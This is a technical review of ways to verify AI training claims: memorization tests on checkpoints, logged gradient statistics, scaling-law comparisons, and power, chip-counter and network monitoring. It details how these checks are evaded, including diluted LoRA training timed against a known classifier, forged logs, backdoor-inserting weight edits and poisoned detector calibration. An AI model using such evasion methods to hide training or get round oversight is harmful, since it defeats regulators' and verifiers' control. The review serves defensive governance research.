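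The spliced record switched from one GPT-2 run to another after the ninth checkpoint. The weights jumped at the switch, and the later checkpoints showed no trace of the data declared before it, whereas in an honest run such traces decline gradually. To detect that these traces are missing, the verifier has to measure losses at more checkpoints than the core protocol requires.

The interpolated checkpoints show what the memorization tests add to the older checks. The false record's validation-loss curve matched that of a normal run exactly, but a memorization test on only 1 percent of the data clearly showed that the usual link between each segment and its checkpoint was missing. The result was the same for interpolation between the 67th and 80th checkpoints of the largest Pythia model.

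The main thing the memorization tests miss is undeclared data, because the declared examples still leave their usual traces. Choi and colleagues altered one GPT-2 training segment at a time, adding either 50 percent more text of the same kind or 5 percent code from GitHub. The memorization test showed no difference, but the weights moved noticeably further in the altered segments. When the researchers retrained those segments on the declared data alone, the results were further from the reported checkpoints than honest repetitions were.

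These additions were fairly large. One segment contained about 490 million tokens, so even the smaller addition came to roughly 25 million tokens of code. With the smallest Pythia model, the researchers added one thirty-second more data of the same kind to a segment near the start, middle or end of training. Retraining still distinguished the altered segments from honest ones, but the researchers report a visible jump in the weights only for the middle segment.

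In the skipped-data experiment, the researchers left out 5, 50 or 95 percent of the declared data and repeated the calculation with 20 random seeds. The bound consistently separated even the 5 percent case from an honest segment. It also worked for the two larger Pythia models, but it was too loose to be useful for the one with 70 million weights. The researchers also tried longer segments with the 1-billion-weight model. When 5,000 steps separated the checkpoints, the bound for honest training was still only about 5 percent. A developer could therefore save checkpoints less often and still submit to this test, although a verifier could hardly tell whether a few percent of the data had been skipped or none.

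The bound also helps detect when a developer has replaced part of the declared data with other data. Replacement keeps the amount of training the same, which can suppress the jump in the weights, but the missing examples still raise the bound.

The results show that the tests can work on small language models. A verifier can learn much less from them about how often the tests would flag an honest run, because Choi and colleagues report the results mainly as plots and do not calculate false-flag rates.

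### What the screen costs

For each segment, the verifier measures the loss on four samples, each equal in size to 1 percent of the segment's data:

- declared examples at the end checkpoint
- the same declared examples at the starting checkpoint
- validation examples at the end checkpoint
- random training examples at the end checkpoint.

Measuring a loss costs about a third as much as training on the same example, because the verifier runs the model forwards but does not compute a gradient. The total is therefore

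4 × 0.01 × ⅓ ≈ 0.013

or 1.3 percent of the computing in the original run. The data-order test also needs the random training examples' loss at the earlier checkpoint. The verifier already has this figure if it uses the same examples at every checkpoint, as the protocol recommends for the validation sample. A fresh sample each time would require a fifth measurement and raise the cost to about 1.7 percent.

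The figure doesn't include hashing the data or retraining any segments. Retraining one of the 18 GPT-2 segments takes about 5.6 percent of the run's compute, more than four times as much as screening all of them, and an unnecessary flag can waste that compute.

For a run of 10²⁶ operations, 1.3 percent would be 1.3 × 10²⁴, roughly 200,000 times the computing used for the whole GPT-2 run. But a large run may not need to sample as large a share of its data, because the precision of the tests depends mostly on the number of examples, and a segment of a large run contains far more of them. For the larger Pythia models, Choi and colleagues could still see the memorization pattern with 0.1 percent of the data, which would reduce the computing needed to about 0.13 percent of the training run's.

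Hardware could be a harder constraint, because the verifier needs chips on which it can repeat segments of the run, though the results need not match bit for bit. Choi and colleagues suggest that if the verifier cannot get such chips, the developer could repeat a chosen segment on its own chips and save more checkpoints along the way. The verifier would run the same tests on these shorter segments and keep dividing them until one was short enough for it to retrain. Choi and colleagues did not test this.

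### Larger models and longer runs

No published study appears to have repeated the full protocol on a larger model, but several have confirmed the memorization effect it depends on. Lesci and colleagues tracked the effect across the Pythia family, including a model with 6.9 billion weights, and found it stronger and more persistent in the larger models. It also followed a stable trend, so measurements on smaller models predicted memorization in larger ones. A verifier might therefore be able to set its thresholds using small models, but nobody has shown that this works.

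*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest successor to the data-order test. The new test checks whether one model derives from another's training run. It measures the probability the finished model assigns to each training example and correlates this with the example's position in the data order. Examples from later in training should on average get higher probabilities. If the developer shuffled its data and the model has no connection with the run, any correlation is due to chance, so the test gives an exact probability of a false alarm.

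They applied the test to models with 1 to 12 billion weights from two open families, Pythia and OLMo. The correlation was usually tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1, but it was clearly detectable with up to a million short samples. Subtracting the scores of an unrelated reference model cut the number of samples needed tenfold, and the same correction might help with the tests on checkpoints. In one OLMo model, the effects of the first epoch's data order were still detectable after training on another 544 billion tokens.

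Kuditipudi and colleagues also found what seems to be a real error in a public training record. According to its documentation, one Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights was trained on a version of the dataset without duplicates. But its scores matched the order of the version with duplicates, and the probability of such a match by chance was about 10⁻⁶⁰. An honest mistake could explain the discrepancy as well as a false claim could. Either way, it is better evidence for the method than a simulated cheat, because the researchers did not plant it. Their test uses only the finished model and the order of the data, so it cannot show which segment of a run is false.

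The order in which a model was trained on its data may be detectable in its internal activations as well as in its predictions. *Fresh in memory* (2025) describes a model trained on six datasets in turn and then on a mixture of all six for 30 more epochs. Before the mixed training, a simple classifier using the model's activations could tell the first dataset from the last with more than 90 percent accuracy. Afterwards, accuracy was still about 63 percent for synthetic data, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

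The signal tends to be weakest late in training. In the smallest Pythia model, the scores of recent examples and validation examples almost overlapped for the last 18 checkpoints, although the effect remained clear in the 1-billion-weight model. One reason may be the amount of data per weight, since Bergsma and colleagues found that memorization shrinks as this ratio rises. Every Pythia model trained on about 300 billion tokens, or more than 4,000 tokens per weight for the smallest model and about 300 for the 1-billion-weight model.

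Another reason is the learning rate, which developers usually reduce towards the end of a run. This is a problem for a verifier because many developers save their best or most specialised data, such as mathematics, code and instructions, for the final phase. Bergsma and colleagues discuss an extreme case, in which Meta trained the Llama 3 model with 405 billion weights on mathematics problems for only about three steps, at a learning rate close to zero. They calculate that the final weights retained almost nothing from those data, so a memorization test would probably fail to confirm that Meta had used them. However, such data also change the model very little, and Meta saw no benefit from them in the large model.

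All of this evidence comes from language models. Choi and colleagues expect the tests may need adjustment for models that repeat a smaller dataset many times, as image models often do. They also leave open whether the effect also occurs under differentially private training, which limits how much a model can retain about any single example.

### Manipulations too small for the screen

*Training Witnesses* (2026) aptly calls memorization an "inclusion heuristic". Memorization tests can support a claim that the declared examples were used to train a model, but they can't establish that nothing else influenced it.

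*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested this weakness by fine-tuning Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion weights. A simulated dishonest training provider trained on the declared data but also pushed each update slightly towards chosen wrong answers. It targeted 100 predictions that the model had got right by a narrow margin. Without any verification, the manipulation changed 86 percent of them. When the provider had to keep its memorization score within the normal range, it still changed 86 percent, although the average shift in the model's scores was about half as large. In a longer run with ten targets, all ten changed while the model's overall accuracy stayed almost the same.

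The comparison does not test the full protocol. Su and colleagues used segments of only ten steps, applied only the memorization score and state that they did not reproduce the complete systems. Retraining and checks on weight changes might have exposed some of the manipulation. But retraining is less reliable on longer segments, which accumulate more hardware noise and so need a wider tolerance. When they compared the weights at the end of each repeated segment, no manipulation succeeded with single-step segments, but all of them succeeded with 2,000-step segments. The segments in the GPT-2 experiment were 1,000 steps long.

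Choi and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap for small direct edits to the weights, which could insert a backdoor without noticeably changing the distance between checkpoints. They also warn that a developer might combine several kinds of cheating so that each hides the signs of another, or misreport settings such as the learning rate to disguise a large weight change. They did not establish whether a developer could do this without harming the model. Baker and colleagues list a related open research challenge, which is how to detect code and data designed to deceive a verifier that repeats only part of a run.

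## Tests on the training statistics a developer reports

The tests on checkpoints give the verifier access to the model's weights, which are large and secret. A lighter check uses only numbers that the training software can log at every step, such as the loss and the size of the gradient. The software already has to compute the gradient, so summarising it takes little extra work. At 113 four-byte numbers per step, the log of a million-step run would take up about 450 megabytes, while one checkpoint of a large model may take up terabytes. A rival who saw the log could learn how well training had gone but couldn't reconstruct the model.

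However, the developer writes the log and can falsify it, so a screen of this kind has to work whether the reported statistics are real or made up.

### What each number can reveal

*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) describes a detailed design for such a screen. Its log contains 13 statistics for the model as a whole, plus the size of the gradient in each layer, so a model with 100 layers would have the 113 numbers assumed above. The table groups the main statistics.

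| Logged number | What it measures | What an unusual value could indicate |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Prediction error on the current batch | Corrupted training, or a log from a different stage of the run |
| Gradient norm | Overall length of the gradient | Scaled-up or suppressed gradients |
| Weight change | Distance the weights moved in the step | Direct edits to the weights |
| Weight norm | Overall size of the weights | Unstable training or invented weights |
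| Spread of the gradient | Percentiles, asymmetry and outliers among its entries | Tampering that affects some weights much more than others |
| Effective signal | How far the entries of the gradient agree in sign | Randomly flipped signs |
| Layer norms | Length of the gradient in each layer | A fault or manipulation confined to one layer |

The weight-change check on checkpoints can only show that a jump happened somewhere within a segment, while a log could narrow it down to a single step. Unlike the weights, the logged numbers can also be compared between runs that started from different random weights.

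The spread matters because a single overall figure can hide a concentrated change. If a gradient has a million entries of size 1 and someone raises 100 of them to 6, the gradient norm rises by less than 0.2 percent, but the average fourth power of the entries, which is used to measure outliers, rises by about 13 percent. Su and colleagues compare many percentiles of the gradient differences for the same reason.

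### SciCheck's reference run

Nguyen and colleagues designed SciCheck for science, where a second researcher verifies a colleague's training run. The verifier trains their own model to learn what honestly reported statistics look like.

1. The developer publishes a blueprint that fixes the dataset, architecture, settings and procedure before either side trains.
2. The verifier follows the blueprint to train a reference model and logs the statistics at every step.
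3. The verifier fits an anomaly detector to this log. The detector is a neural network that reads 30 consecutive steps at a time and gives a high score to steps that do not fit the patterns it has learned. The verifier sets a cut-off that only 1 percent of steps in a held-back part of the reference log exceed.
4. The developer trains its model, submits its own log and commits to its checkpoints at the end of each epoch.
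5. The verifier rejects the run if more than 30 percent of its steps score above the cut-off, or if its average effective signal is below 40 percent of the reference run's. It also rejects the run if more than 5 percent of steps nearly duplicate the step one epoch earlier, because a developer might copy an old stretch of the log to fill a gap.
6. The verifier retrains ten randomly chosen segments of 50 steps each and compares the resulting weights with the committed ones.

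Only the last step needs checkpoints.

### How flipped signs lower the effective signal

The effective signal is the one statistic in the log whose response to tampering Nguyen and colleagues derive mathematically. For a gradient with entries g₁ to gₙ it is

effective signal = (mean of g)² ÷ (mean of g²)

The effective signal equals 1 if all the entries are the same and 0 if the positive and negative entries cancel out. For the entries 3, 1, 1 and −1, the mean is 1 and the mean square is 3, so the effective signal is one third.

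Now suppose that a developer flips the sign of each entry with probability s. The squares don't change, so the denominator stays the same. An entry g keeps its value with probability 1 − s and becomes −g with probability s, so its expected value is

(1 − s) × g − s × g = (1 − 2s) × g

The mean therefore shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2s, and because the numerator is the square of the mean,

new effective signal ≈ (1 − 2s)² × old effective signal

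The effective signal falls to 64 percent of its honest value at s = 0.1, to 16 percent at s = 0.3, and to zero at s = 0.5. The exact expression also includes the term 4s(1 − s) ÷ n, which is negligible when the gradient has 100,000 entries or more.

The formula also gives the weakest tampering the check can catch. If honest runs had exactly the same effective signal as the reference run, a cut-off of 40 percent would catch any fraction s of flipped signs above ½ × (1 − √0.4), or about 18 percent. Honest runs in the experiments had slightly less signal than that, which put the threshold between 14 and 18 percent, depending on the architecture. As predicted, the check caught every run with 30 or 50 percent of signs flipped. At 10 percent, it caught no runs for two of the three architectures and 29 percent of runs for the third.

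A regulated developer that wants a capable model has little reason to damage its own gradients by flipping their signs, though. Sign flipping comes from research on saboteurs in distributed training. A developer that trains on forbidden data computes normal gradients on that data, and the derivation gives no reason to expect the effective signal to fall.

### What the experiments found

Nguyen and colleagues tested SciCheck on three small networks: one that classified particle-physics events, one that told cats from dogs, and one that compressed and reconstructed images of handwritten digits. Each network came in three sizes, from about 100,000 to 500,000 weights. They used three random seeds per size, which made 27 reference runs. The verifier compared each reference run with 60 submitted runs, 15 of them honest, for a total of 1,620 comparisons.

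In the dishonest runs, the developer cheated in one of three ways, each at severities of 10, 30 and 50 percent. In the first, the developer flipped gradient signs. In the second, it corrupted a share of the training data, for instance by swapping labels. In the third, it fabricated part of the run by stopping early and filling the rest of the log with copies of the last genuine epoch, plus a little random noise.

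The researchers measured accuracy with the F1 score, which penalises both missed violations and wrongly rejected honest runs:

F1 = 2 × caught ÷ (2 × caught + wrongly rejected + missed)

They calculated it separately for each kind and severity of cheating, comparing five dishonest runs with the 15 honest ones. A verifier that rejected every run would catch all five dishonest runs and wrongly reject all 15 honest ones, for a score of 10 ÷ 25, or 0.40.

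| Method | Physics events | Cats and dogs | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| All checks, including segment retraining | 0.966 | 0.906 | 0.976 |
| Statistics alone, after calibration | 0.558 | 0.433 | 0.609 |
| Rejecting every run | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Segment retraining alone matched the full procedure for two of the networks. For the cat-and-dog classifier it scored slightly higher, at 0.922, because the full procedure's effective-signal check wrongly flagged some runs. The full procedure rejected every run with flipped signs or corrupted data. It missed only fabricated runs, mostly those in which the developer had skipped a tenth of the training.

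The statistics did worse even though Nguyen and colleagues had adjusted the cut-offs for each architecture. A score close to 0.40 means that many violations got through. The verifier was still more useful than one that rejects every run, because it was calibrated to reject fewer than 5 percent of honest runs, although that limit did not fully hold for new reference runs. The anomaly detector itself added little, since two much simpler standard detectors came within 0.05 of its score when combined with the effective-signal check. The anomaly detector was clearly useful against corrupted labels in the physics classifier, where it scored a corrupted run as more anomalous than an honest one 98 percent of the time.

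No detector could reliably separate fabricated logs from honest ones at any cut-off. Given one fabricated and one honest run, the detectors ranked the fabricated one as more anomalous at most 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The check for copied stretches never fired, because it looks for steps that differ from those an epoch earlier by no more than 2 percent of the usual step-to-step change, and the forger's noise was about 10 percent of that change.

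This forgery took almost no skill or computing. A developer could cheat more effectively by running the declared training, submitting that log and delivering a different model. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that such a log would pass. The comparison with a reference run can therefore catch a departure from the declared training only if the developer reports its statistics truthfully, so it is better suited to finding honest developers' software faults than deliberate cheating.

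### When a reference run is worth its cost

For a single submission, SciCheck takes more computing than retraining the model. Across the three architectures and sizes, verification took between 1.5 and 2.3 times as long as one full training run. For the medium-sized physics classifier, retraining took 24.8 seconds and verification took 51.6 seconds. Retraining the ten segments took only 0.38 seconds of the verification time, and almost all the rest was spent training the reference model and fitting the detector.

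Nguyen and colleagues reply that retraining from a different random start produces different weights, so it cannot by itself show whether the submitted run was honest. Their point is fair when the verifier has no checkpoints. But a verifier with a committed transcript can already judge the run by retraining segments of it, and in these experiments it would have lost almost nothing by skipping the reference run.

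The cost looks better if many runs share a blueprint, because the verifier can reuse the reference run. For the physics classifier, the fixed cost is about 2.1 retrainings, so for n submitted runs the share per run is

2.1 ÷ n

plus the small cost of checking each one. With the 60 runs per reference model in the experiment, this comes to about 3.5 percent of a retraining. It would take about 160 runs to bring it down to the 1.3 percent that Choi and colleagues calculated for their tests on checkpoints. A company that fine-tunes the same model for many customers might do similar jobs that often, although the data would usually differ. Nobody pretrains a frontier model 160 times from one blueprint.

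Su and colleagues found that limits could be reused more widely in their scheme for outsourced fine-tuning. They compare the gradients from the original training with those from a repetition, and use a short early stretch of honest training to set limits on the difference. The same limits worked for other datasets, input lengths and chips, wrongly rejecting 0.055 percent of honest training on average and 1.1 percent at most. However, a repetition starts from the same weights and uses the same batches, so an honest repetition differs from the original much less than separate runs differ from each other.

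### Could the reference run be smaller?

Training the reference model for fewer steps would save the verifier computing, but one of the SciCheck experiments suggests that this is risky. The verifier had 30 percent as much data as the developer but normally trained for as many steps. When it instead trained for as many epochs, which took only about 30 percent of the steps, the effective-signal check began rejecting honest runs. The share rejected rose from zero to 8.9 percent for the physics classifier and reached 4.4 percent for the cat-and-dog classifier. The average effective signal probably depends on how far training has progressed, in which case a short run is a poor reference for a long one. Giving the verifier the full dataset made no clear difference.

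Another option is to train a smaller model to the end. Loss curves from models of different sizes start and finish at different values, but they can have the same shape. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, rescaled each curve as

normalized loss(x) = (L(x) − L₀) ÷ (L(1) − L₀)

where x is the fraction of training completed, L(x) is the loss at that point and L₀ is the estimated floor that the loss approaches as models grow. They trained language-model-like networks of about 10 to 80 million weights on images and chess games. The rescaled curves nearly coincided. When the learning rate fell to zero during training, the curves for different sizes differed less, over much of the run, than the loss of one model varied between random seeds. The agreement broke down when the researchers scaled the learning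 rate or the amount of data badly.

Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling with Collapse*, found the same pattern in language models of up to 3.9 billion weights and used it to diagnose a fault. The training loss of their model with 1.8 billion weights rose visibly only after 90 percent of the run. When they laid its curve over a reference curve from a model with 500 million weights, they saw that it had begun to diverge at about 60 percent, when the job restarted on a different allocation of computing resources. The cause was a numerical error in the code that calculated the loss, which occurred only with certain batch sizes per chip. After they fixed it and restarted from an earlier point, the curve followed the reference closely.

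Training a small model takes much less computing than a full-size reference run. At a fixed number of tokens per weight, a model a tenth of the size needs a tenth of the data, and so about 1 percent of the computing. The 500-million-weight reference would have needed about 8 percent. The curves match only if the runs have the same learning-rate schedule and the same number of tokens per weight, and the optimizer averages its updates over the same fraction of the run. Meta's Llama 2 models differed in these respects, and their curves did not match. A verifier would have to match the small model's settings to those declared for the large one.

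Even then, honest runs can depart from the common curve. In the series that Bergsma and colleagues trained on 234 tokens per weight, the larger models did so late in training because their loss on the training data improved more than expected. *Abra* (2026) describes loss curves that also agree across sizes in diffusion models, which generate images, so the method may extend beyond language models. But all three studies concern the loss, and Nguyen and colleagues trained a separate reference for each model size, so their results do not show whether gradient statistics also carry over from one size to another.

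A verifier might be able to check a reported training curve against a formula's prediction without training anything. Bergsma and colleagues fitted a formula to models with 111 million weights, and it closely predicted the curve of a model with 3.3 billion, which took about 1,000 times as much computing to train. But a dishonest developer could use the same formula to draw a convincing curve for a run that never took place. Better predictions make this forgery easier, unless the verifier also checks the log against something the developer cannot freely invent.

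### Loss and scaling laws

The shape of a loss curve says nothing about whether its final value is plausible. Baker and colleagues suggest checking the performance of the checkpoints against scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. A common form is

L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and researchers estimate E, A, B, α and β from smaller runs. A loss well below the prediction could mean that the developer trained on more data than it declared. A loss well above it could mean that the developer did less useful training, perhaps because it padded the code with pointless operations to account for chips that were really busy with a secret run. Baker and colleagues regard padding of that kind as harder to detect than the other ways of inflating declared computing that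 they consider.

They also propose a test for data designed to steer the weights, which the seed scheme of Choi and colleagues does not cover. The verifier would sample gradients from the run and check that most are not highly similar to one another.

*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, 2024) fits more than 1,000 scaling laws to losses from 485 published models. The best typical error was about 4 percent, and changing only the random seed can alter a model's loss by up to 3.5 percent. In one set of experiments cited in the paper, doubling the number of training tokens lowered the loss of models with 400 million weights by roughly 4 percent. A developer could therefore train such a model on twice the declared data and still be within the usual error of the predicted loss. Comparing reported and predicted loss would not help a regulator detect 25 percent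 of extra training just below a legal threshold. It would be more useful for detecting gross misstatements, since training on 30 times as many tokens changed the loss by 50 percent in the same experiments.

The prediction error also varies greatly between model families. Choshen and colleagues predicted the loss of a 7-billion-weight OLMo model to within 1 percent from checkpoints of a 1-billion-weight model. For OPT, an earlier family from Meta, predictions for the 175-billion-weight model were off by 15 to 37 percent, depending on which smaller model they started from. Honest mistakes in training can change the loss by even more, as with two versions of one Pythia model, released before and after its developers corrected inconsistencies in the code, which differ in loss by 40 percent.

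Disputes over a flag would be hard to settle, because the two sides could fit different scaling laws to the same runs. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers and showed that small choices, such as how to count weights or which checkpoints to include, can change the result. Only 19 of the papers came with analysis code, and only 13 involved models of more than 2 billion weights. Researchers disagree about how far beyond the tested sizes a law remains accurate. Baker and colleagues also caution that such trends are imprecise and may hold only in a limited domain.

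The run's own early checkpoints are a closer comparison than a different model. Choshen and colleagues found that they could generally estimate the final loss from about the first third of training. A verifier could measure the loss at the early checkpoints and check whether the later ones continue the trend. This might reveal a change partway through the run, but not undeclared data used from the beginning, because that data would have affected the whole trend.

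### Tying the log to committed computation

A commitment prevents the developer from rewriting its log later, but the log could still be false. To establish that it is true, the verifier has to recompute some of its numbers from data and checkpoints that the developer has also committed.

Some checks on the reported statistics take very little computing. The verifier can calculate the weight norm from any checkpoint and compare it with the logged value for that step. It can also add up the logged sizes of the weight changes between one checkpoint and the next. If the sum is smaller than the straight-line distance between the two checkpoints, the log is false. The verifier can recompute the loss and all the gradient statistics for the step after a checkpoint, using the next batch in the declared order. If checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, recomputing one step per interval adds about 0.1 percent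 to the run's computing.

A developer that knows which steps are easy to check could log those correctly and invent the rest, so the verifier needs to test steps the developer cannot predict. It can do this by retraining a randomly chosen segment. Retraining produces the loss and gradients at every step, so the verifier can check the log for the whole segment as well as the final weights. Nguyen and colleagues propose this comparison as future work. The verifier must choose the segment after the developer has committed to both the log and the checkpoints.

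The checkpoints and the submitted model also have to come from the same run. In the current SciCheck design, a developer could commit segments from an honest run and submit a model from a different one. Nguyen and colleagues suggest checking that each segment starts with the final weights of the previous segment, and that the last segment ends with the weights of the submitted model. The verifier can do this by comparing hashes, without loading any weights.

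## Tests on power use, network traffic and chip counters

A developer that controls its data, checkpoints and logs can make them consistent with each other while also training a second model that appears in none of them. To find that second run, the verifier has to observe the chips. It can measure power use, network traffic and chip activity to investigate two limited questions: whether large-scale training took place on a set of chips, and whether the declared work explains all the computing they did. Most of these measurements don't require access to the weights or the training data.

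### How training differs from inference

In each training step, the chips run a batch forwards through the model, run a backward pass to compute the gradient, exchange gradients with one another and update the weights, in that order. Inference needs only the forward pass, which takes about half as much computing as the backward pass.

Chips draw more power while they compute than while they exchange gradients. In a large run, every chip waits for the slowest before starting the next step, so the whole cluster's power rises and falls about once a second, with a burst of traffic between chips at each fall (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*).

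Inference is less regular than training. The model first reads the prompt, which keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy, and then generates its answer token by token, at a pace that depends mainly on memory speed. Requests start and finish at different times, and the serving software regroups them at every step. Chips may exchange intermediate results, but not gradients. Counters that record how busy a chip is tend to show idle gaps and abrupt changes.

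The level of activity alone cannot distinguish training from other workloads. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested 286 non-training configurations chosen as difficult cases. In 101 of them, the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic was within the range typical of training. A classifier therefore needs data on how the readings change over time.

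### A classifier that reads chip counters

Rahman and Tajdari built such a classifier from nine readings that Nvidia's management software already provides: power, temperature, two clock speeds, memory in use, two measures of how busy the chip and its memory are, and traffic to and from the rest of the computer. They took each reading once a second, which did not measurably slow the work.

The researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip, about 117 chip-hours in all. Of these, 867 were training runs, and the researchers disguised 421 of them. The remaining runs were not training but inference and other work such as physics simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. For each 30-second window, the software calculated 166 features, including averages, spread and periodicity. A random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees, then labelled the window.

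The version described for deployment uses two forests. The first detects whether the work is machine learning, and the second whether it is training. The second forest ignores absolute levels of power, memory and clock speed, so a developer cannot get past it just by running a chip at levels typical of inference.

The classifier was 98.2 percent accurate and wrongly labelled 3.06 percent of other work as training. At that error rate, it would flag about 300 chips as training at any moment in a data center with 10,000 chips running only inference. A verifier would have to wait for a pattern of flags before investigating.

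Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds inventing disguises and retraining the classifier to recognise them. It detected every disguise it had trained on. But a verifier will not have examples of every disguise, so a more useful test is to leave one of the 20 families of disguise out of the training data and check whether the classifier still detects it. In this test, detection fell below 90 percent for five families.

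| Disguise left out of the classifier's training data | Training detected |
|---|---|
| Keeping the chip's utilization low | 59.1% |
| Steering utilization with a feedback controller | 80.4% |
| Mixing training with 2 to 20 times as much inference | 87.3% |
| Diluted fine-tuning of the whole model, designed with knowledge of the classifier | 87.4% |
| Diluted low-rank adaptation, designed with knowledge of the classifier | 42.6% |

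Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights, so it leaves a faint trace even before the developer mixes it with other work. In the last two rows, the evader knew how the previous classifier worked. One method was to run four seconds of training across the boundary between two five-second windows, so that it filled less than half of each. Another was to run a copy of the classifier and switch to other work whenever the estimated probability of training reached 30 percent.

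Rahman and Tajdari argue that diluting or slowing down training would cost too much at the scale of a frontier model. This is persuasive for a developer that would have to invent other work to hide its training. It is less persuasive for a company with millions of users, which already runs inference on a huge scale and could use that paid work as cover.

The classifier did better on training spread over several chips, detecting at least 99.6 percent of it under each disguise. Rahman and Tajdari attribute this partly to the traffic over NVLink, Nvidia's direct connection between chips. But none of their nine counters measures NVLink traffic, so the classifier could only have detected it indirectly. Their largest setup was a single server with eight chips, and they leave runs across many servers to future work.

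### Measuring current from outside the chip

A probe around a power cable lets the verifier measure current without relying on the developer's software. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded the current of one Nvidia H200 chip ten million times a second. They used 930 five-second recordings to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models that were not in the classifier's training data. The weight update at the end of each step was an especially clear sign of training.

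*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) also tested four disguises, again leaving each out of the detector's training data in turn. The detector caught at least 99 percent of the training under three of them. It again did worst on diluted LoRA, catching between 48 and 88 percent. A second test, which looked for individual weight updates, raised that to at least 98 percent.

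Kimpson taught a detector to recognize the declared work, rather than training, and to flag everything else, so it needed no examples of evasion. He recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 running a small language model with 168 million weights. The declared work was reading prompts, generating tokens and idling. On a test day he hid short episodes of training within token generation, and the detector found all 188 that he scored, typically within three seconds.

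It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for most of that time. It raised none during token generation, but the test included less than half an hour of that, so the result is statistically compatible with as many as six false alarms an hour.

The method depends on accurate recordings of the declared work. When Kimpson left idling out of these recordings, the detector gave an alarm for 99.97 percent of the chip's idle time, so a verifier would soon notice the mistake. A developer that secretly trains during the recording can cause a more dangerous failure. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 that set the alarm threshold, the detector no longer flagged any part of one hidden run. It also gave no alarms on declared work, so a verifier would see no sign of the failure. He recommends that the verifier witness the recordings and later test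 the detector with known training that resembles the declared work as closely as a hidden run might.

An alarm from this detector means only that the chip did something undeclared. The detector responded just as strongly to non-AI work, and to a training program that discarded every update and so never changed the model. The readings also can't identify the training data, because two runs of the same model on equal amounts of text draw about the same power, whether the text is poetry or exploit code.

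### One meter for a whole facility

Putting a probe on every chip in a cluster of thousands would take a lot of work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham therefore studied what a verifier could learn from a single meter on a data center's power supply. They looked for the once-a-second rhythm of training. Because overheating chips and congested networks make the rhythm drift, they used a tracking method from sonar that follows a signal as its frequency changes.

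In simulations, the method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs within five minutes, at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. A meter that took two readings a second was fast enough. Only one of eight disguises, extreme variation in the amount of work per step, defeated the tracker. Its strongest form hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations, but the verifier still caught at least 87 percent of such runs over a full day. In small training experiments, this disguise also required 93 to 267 percent more computing to reach the same loss.

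Kimpson and colleagues had no recordings from a real facility, so they simulated both training and inference with a mathematical model. The method detects any load with a similar rhythm, whether or not it is training.

Publicly funded clusters could help supply the missing evidence. One proposal is for them to publish chip counters from real runs, labelled by type of work, in an open archive, so that researchers in different countries could develop classifiers and common standards on the same data. Data from power meters and network taps could be added later. Switzerland's Alps system, with more than 10,000 Nvidia chips, is a possible starting point because it trained Apertus, a model with open weights and training data. The archive would show what honest work looks like on large clusters. It would not check anyone who had a reason to cheat, because participation would be voluntary and the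 counters could be forged. A developer might also use its participation to argue that stricter checks were unnecessary.

### Network taps

A network tap copies the data passing along a cable. Taps between chips could give the verifier the gradients and intermediate results, which are far more specific than a power reading. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides vet the taps and that the analysis be confidential and reveal only discrepancies from the declared work. Some versions could be added to existing clusters, but the strongest would need redesigned hardware next to the chips. Nobody has yet shown how to confirm from internal traffic that a cluster ran the claimed work and nothing else.

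Tapping only the cables that enter and leave a facility would be simpler. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) of its workshop papers outlines a design by Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues that would pass all such data through a gateway that both sides understand. The gateway would remove hidden messages and send hashes of the data off site. Auditors would not see the data, but they could later challenge the facility's owner to send inputs again and check that the hashes match. A developer could still train a secret model inside, but would find it much harder to get the model out. This kind of tap preserves evidence for a later check but does not by itself show what kind of work the facility is doing.

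### Does the declared work explain the computing?

Compute accounting addresses the second question. The verifier estimates how much computing the chips did, or could have done, and subtracts the amount needed for the declared work. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to do this with sensors outside the chips.

| Method | What the verifier measures | How much the declared work explains | Main difficulty |
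|---|---|---|---|
| Assume efficient software | Chip-hours in use | The chip-hours that an efficient developer would need for the declared operations | Efficiency varies widely |
| Estimate operations | Operations, inferred from power and other readings | The declared operations, plus an allowance for repeated ones | Energy per operation varies |
| Match physical patterns | Chip-hours in use | The chip-hours whose power or traffic pattern fits the declared work | A developer might do the work in fewer chip-hours and preserve the pattern |

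All three rely on other tests, such as segment retraining, to establish that the declared work really took place.

The first method depends on utilization, the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful operations. The formula is

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilization)

Suppose a developer used 10,000 chips for 1,000 hours (ten million chip-hours), and each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second. At full speed, the cluster could have done 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. The developer declares that it did 1.3 × 10²⁵.

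| Assumed utilization | Chip-hours explained | Room for undeclared operations |
|---|---|---|
| 36% | About 100% | Almost none |
| 40% | About 90% | 1.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 50% | About 72% | 5 × 10²⁴ |

The same declaration can therefore account for all the chip-hours or leave more than a quarter of them unexplained. If the developer's software really achieved 50 percent, it could have finished the declared work in about 7.2 million chip-hours and used the other 2.8 million for a secret run. Over two such periods, or about 12 weeks, the secret run could reach 10²⁵ operations, the threshold in the EU AI Act.

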